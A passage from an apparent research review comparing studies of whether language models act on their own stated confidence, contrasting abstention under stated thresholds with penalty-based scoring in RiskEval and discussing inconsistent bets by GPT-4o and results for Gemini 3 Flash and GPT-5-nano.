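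These probabilities were about the weather, whereas ConfTuner and similar methods train a model's confidence in its own answers. The experiment still supports Kumaran's concern that a model's reports can improve without changing its decisions. But the size of the effect varied. On a task with the same kind of tables as the main test, training on probabilities alone reduced total loss by 0.031 in separate conversations, more than half the improvement in belief loss.

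### Stated thresholds and penalties

In phase 4 of the DeepMind study, models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. In RiskEval, where models had to derive the threshold from a penalty for wrong answers, they answered almost every question however large the penalty was.

Having to calculate the threshold may be one obstacle. A penalty of 4 points implies a threshold of 80%, which the phase 4 prompt would have stated. GPT-5.5's results without reasoning show that a model can get such decisions wrong even when it has the probability. But this can't be the whole explanation, because RiskEval included reasoning models such as GPT-5-mini, for which dividing 4 by 5 is easy.

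How the prompts presented the decision probably matters more. The phase 4 prompt instructed models to judge their chance of being correct, compare it with the threshold and then choose. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a yes or no to each contract. The RiskEval prompt instructed models to give their best answer and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rules. A model that has learned to answer questions may never treat abstaining as a real option unless the prompt presents it as one. Aggarwal's results fit this explanation, since models offered far fewer baseless forecasts when the prompt made them decide first whether the question was predictable.

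Another difference is that abstaining in phase 4 brought help from a model that knew all the answers, while in RiskEval it earned nothing. A model trained to be helpful might well abstain more often in phase 4, even with the same threshold.

Stating a threshold does not always work either, as Gemma's response to the original prompt shows. The studies also differ less than they first appear to, because GPT-4o responded to the threshold but missed it by a wide margin. A direct test would give the same models the same questions with a stated threshold, an equivalent penalty, or both, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. None of these studies did that for models' confidence in their own answers.

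### Which conflicts are real

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different standards. The DeepMind study tests whether a model abstains more often when it is less confident. RiskEval measures whether it abstains whenever its confidence is below the right threshold. GPT-4o meets the first standard but would often fail the second. At a confidence of 80% and a threshold of 60%, it should always answer, but the fitted curve implies that it abstained about 61% of the time.

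The use of separate prompts explains another part of the mismatch between confidence and bets. Pal and colleagues measured the two in different conversations, which creates some inconsistency, as Smolin and Wilder and Sun and colleagues show. This is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's reversed bets, which were too frequent to come from noise alone. The DeepMind study also measured GPT-4o's confidence in a separate prompt, and that confidence predicted the model's behaviour in the right direction.

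The task is a better explanation for GPT-4o's reversed bets. Smolin and Wilder's bets had fixed payoffs, while Pal and colleagues showed the model a market price that was both the cost of the bet and evidence about the outcome. A model could mishandle a price with both roles and still use its confidence sensibly elsewhere. But no one has tested this, so the reversed bets remain unexplained.

Stronger models are more consistent in the studies by Smolin and Wilder and by Yamin and colleagues, and the models that Pal and colleagues tested were old. But differences in capability can't explain all of the mixed results, because Gemini 3 Flash did well in one study and poorly in another. In Sun and colleagues' test with three features and high reasoning effort, its decision loss was zero to three decimal places. In RiskEval, most of its decisions on GPQA at high penalties went against its confidence.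 The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because those decisions were usually wrong by a small margin and Sun and colleagues tested no threshold above 0.9. Still, the same model can follow its beliefs closely when choosing between two labels and then answer questions that it should skip, given its own confidence.

The conflict is clearest for GPT-5-nano, which answered GPQA questions in RiskEval even though the confidence it stated in the same reply was fairly well calibrated and usually far below the threshold. Neither noise between prompts nor a strict standard can explain this. The positive results show that models can use their confidence, and that the strongest ones often do so accurately when a prompt sets out the decision clearly, but not that a model will do so when the scoring rules mention abstaining in only one line.
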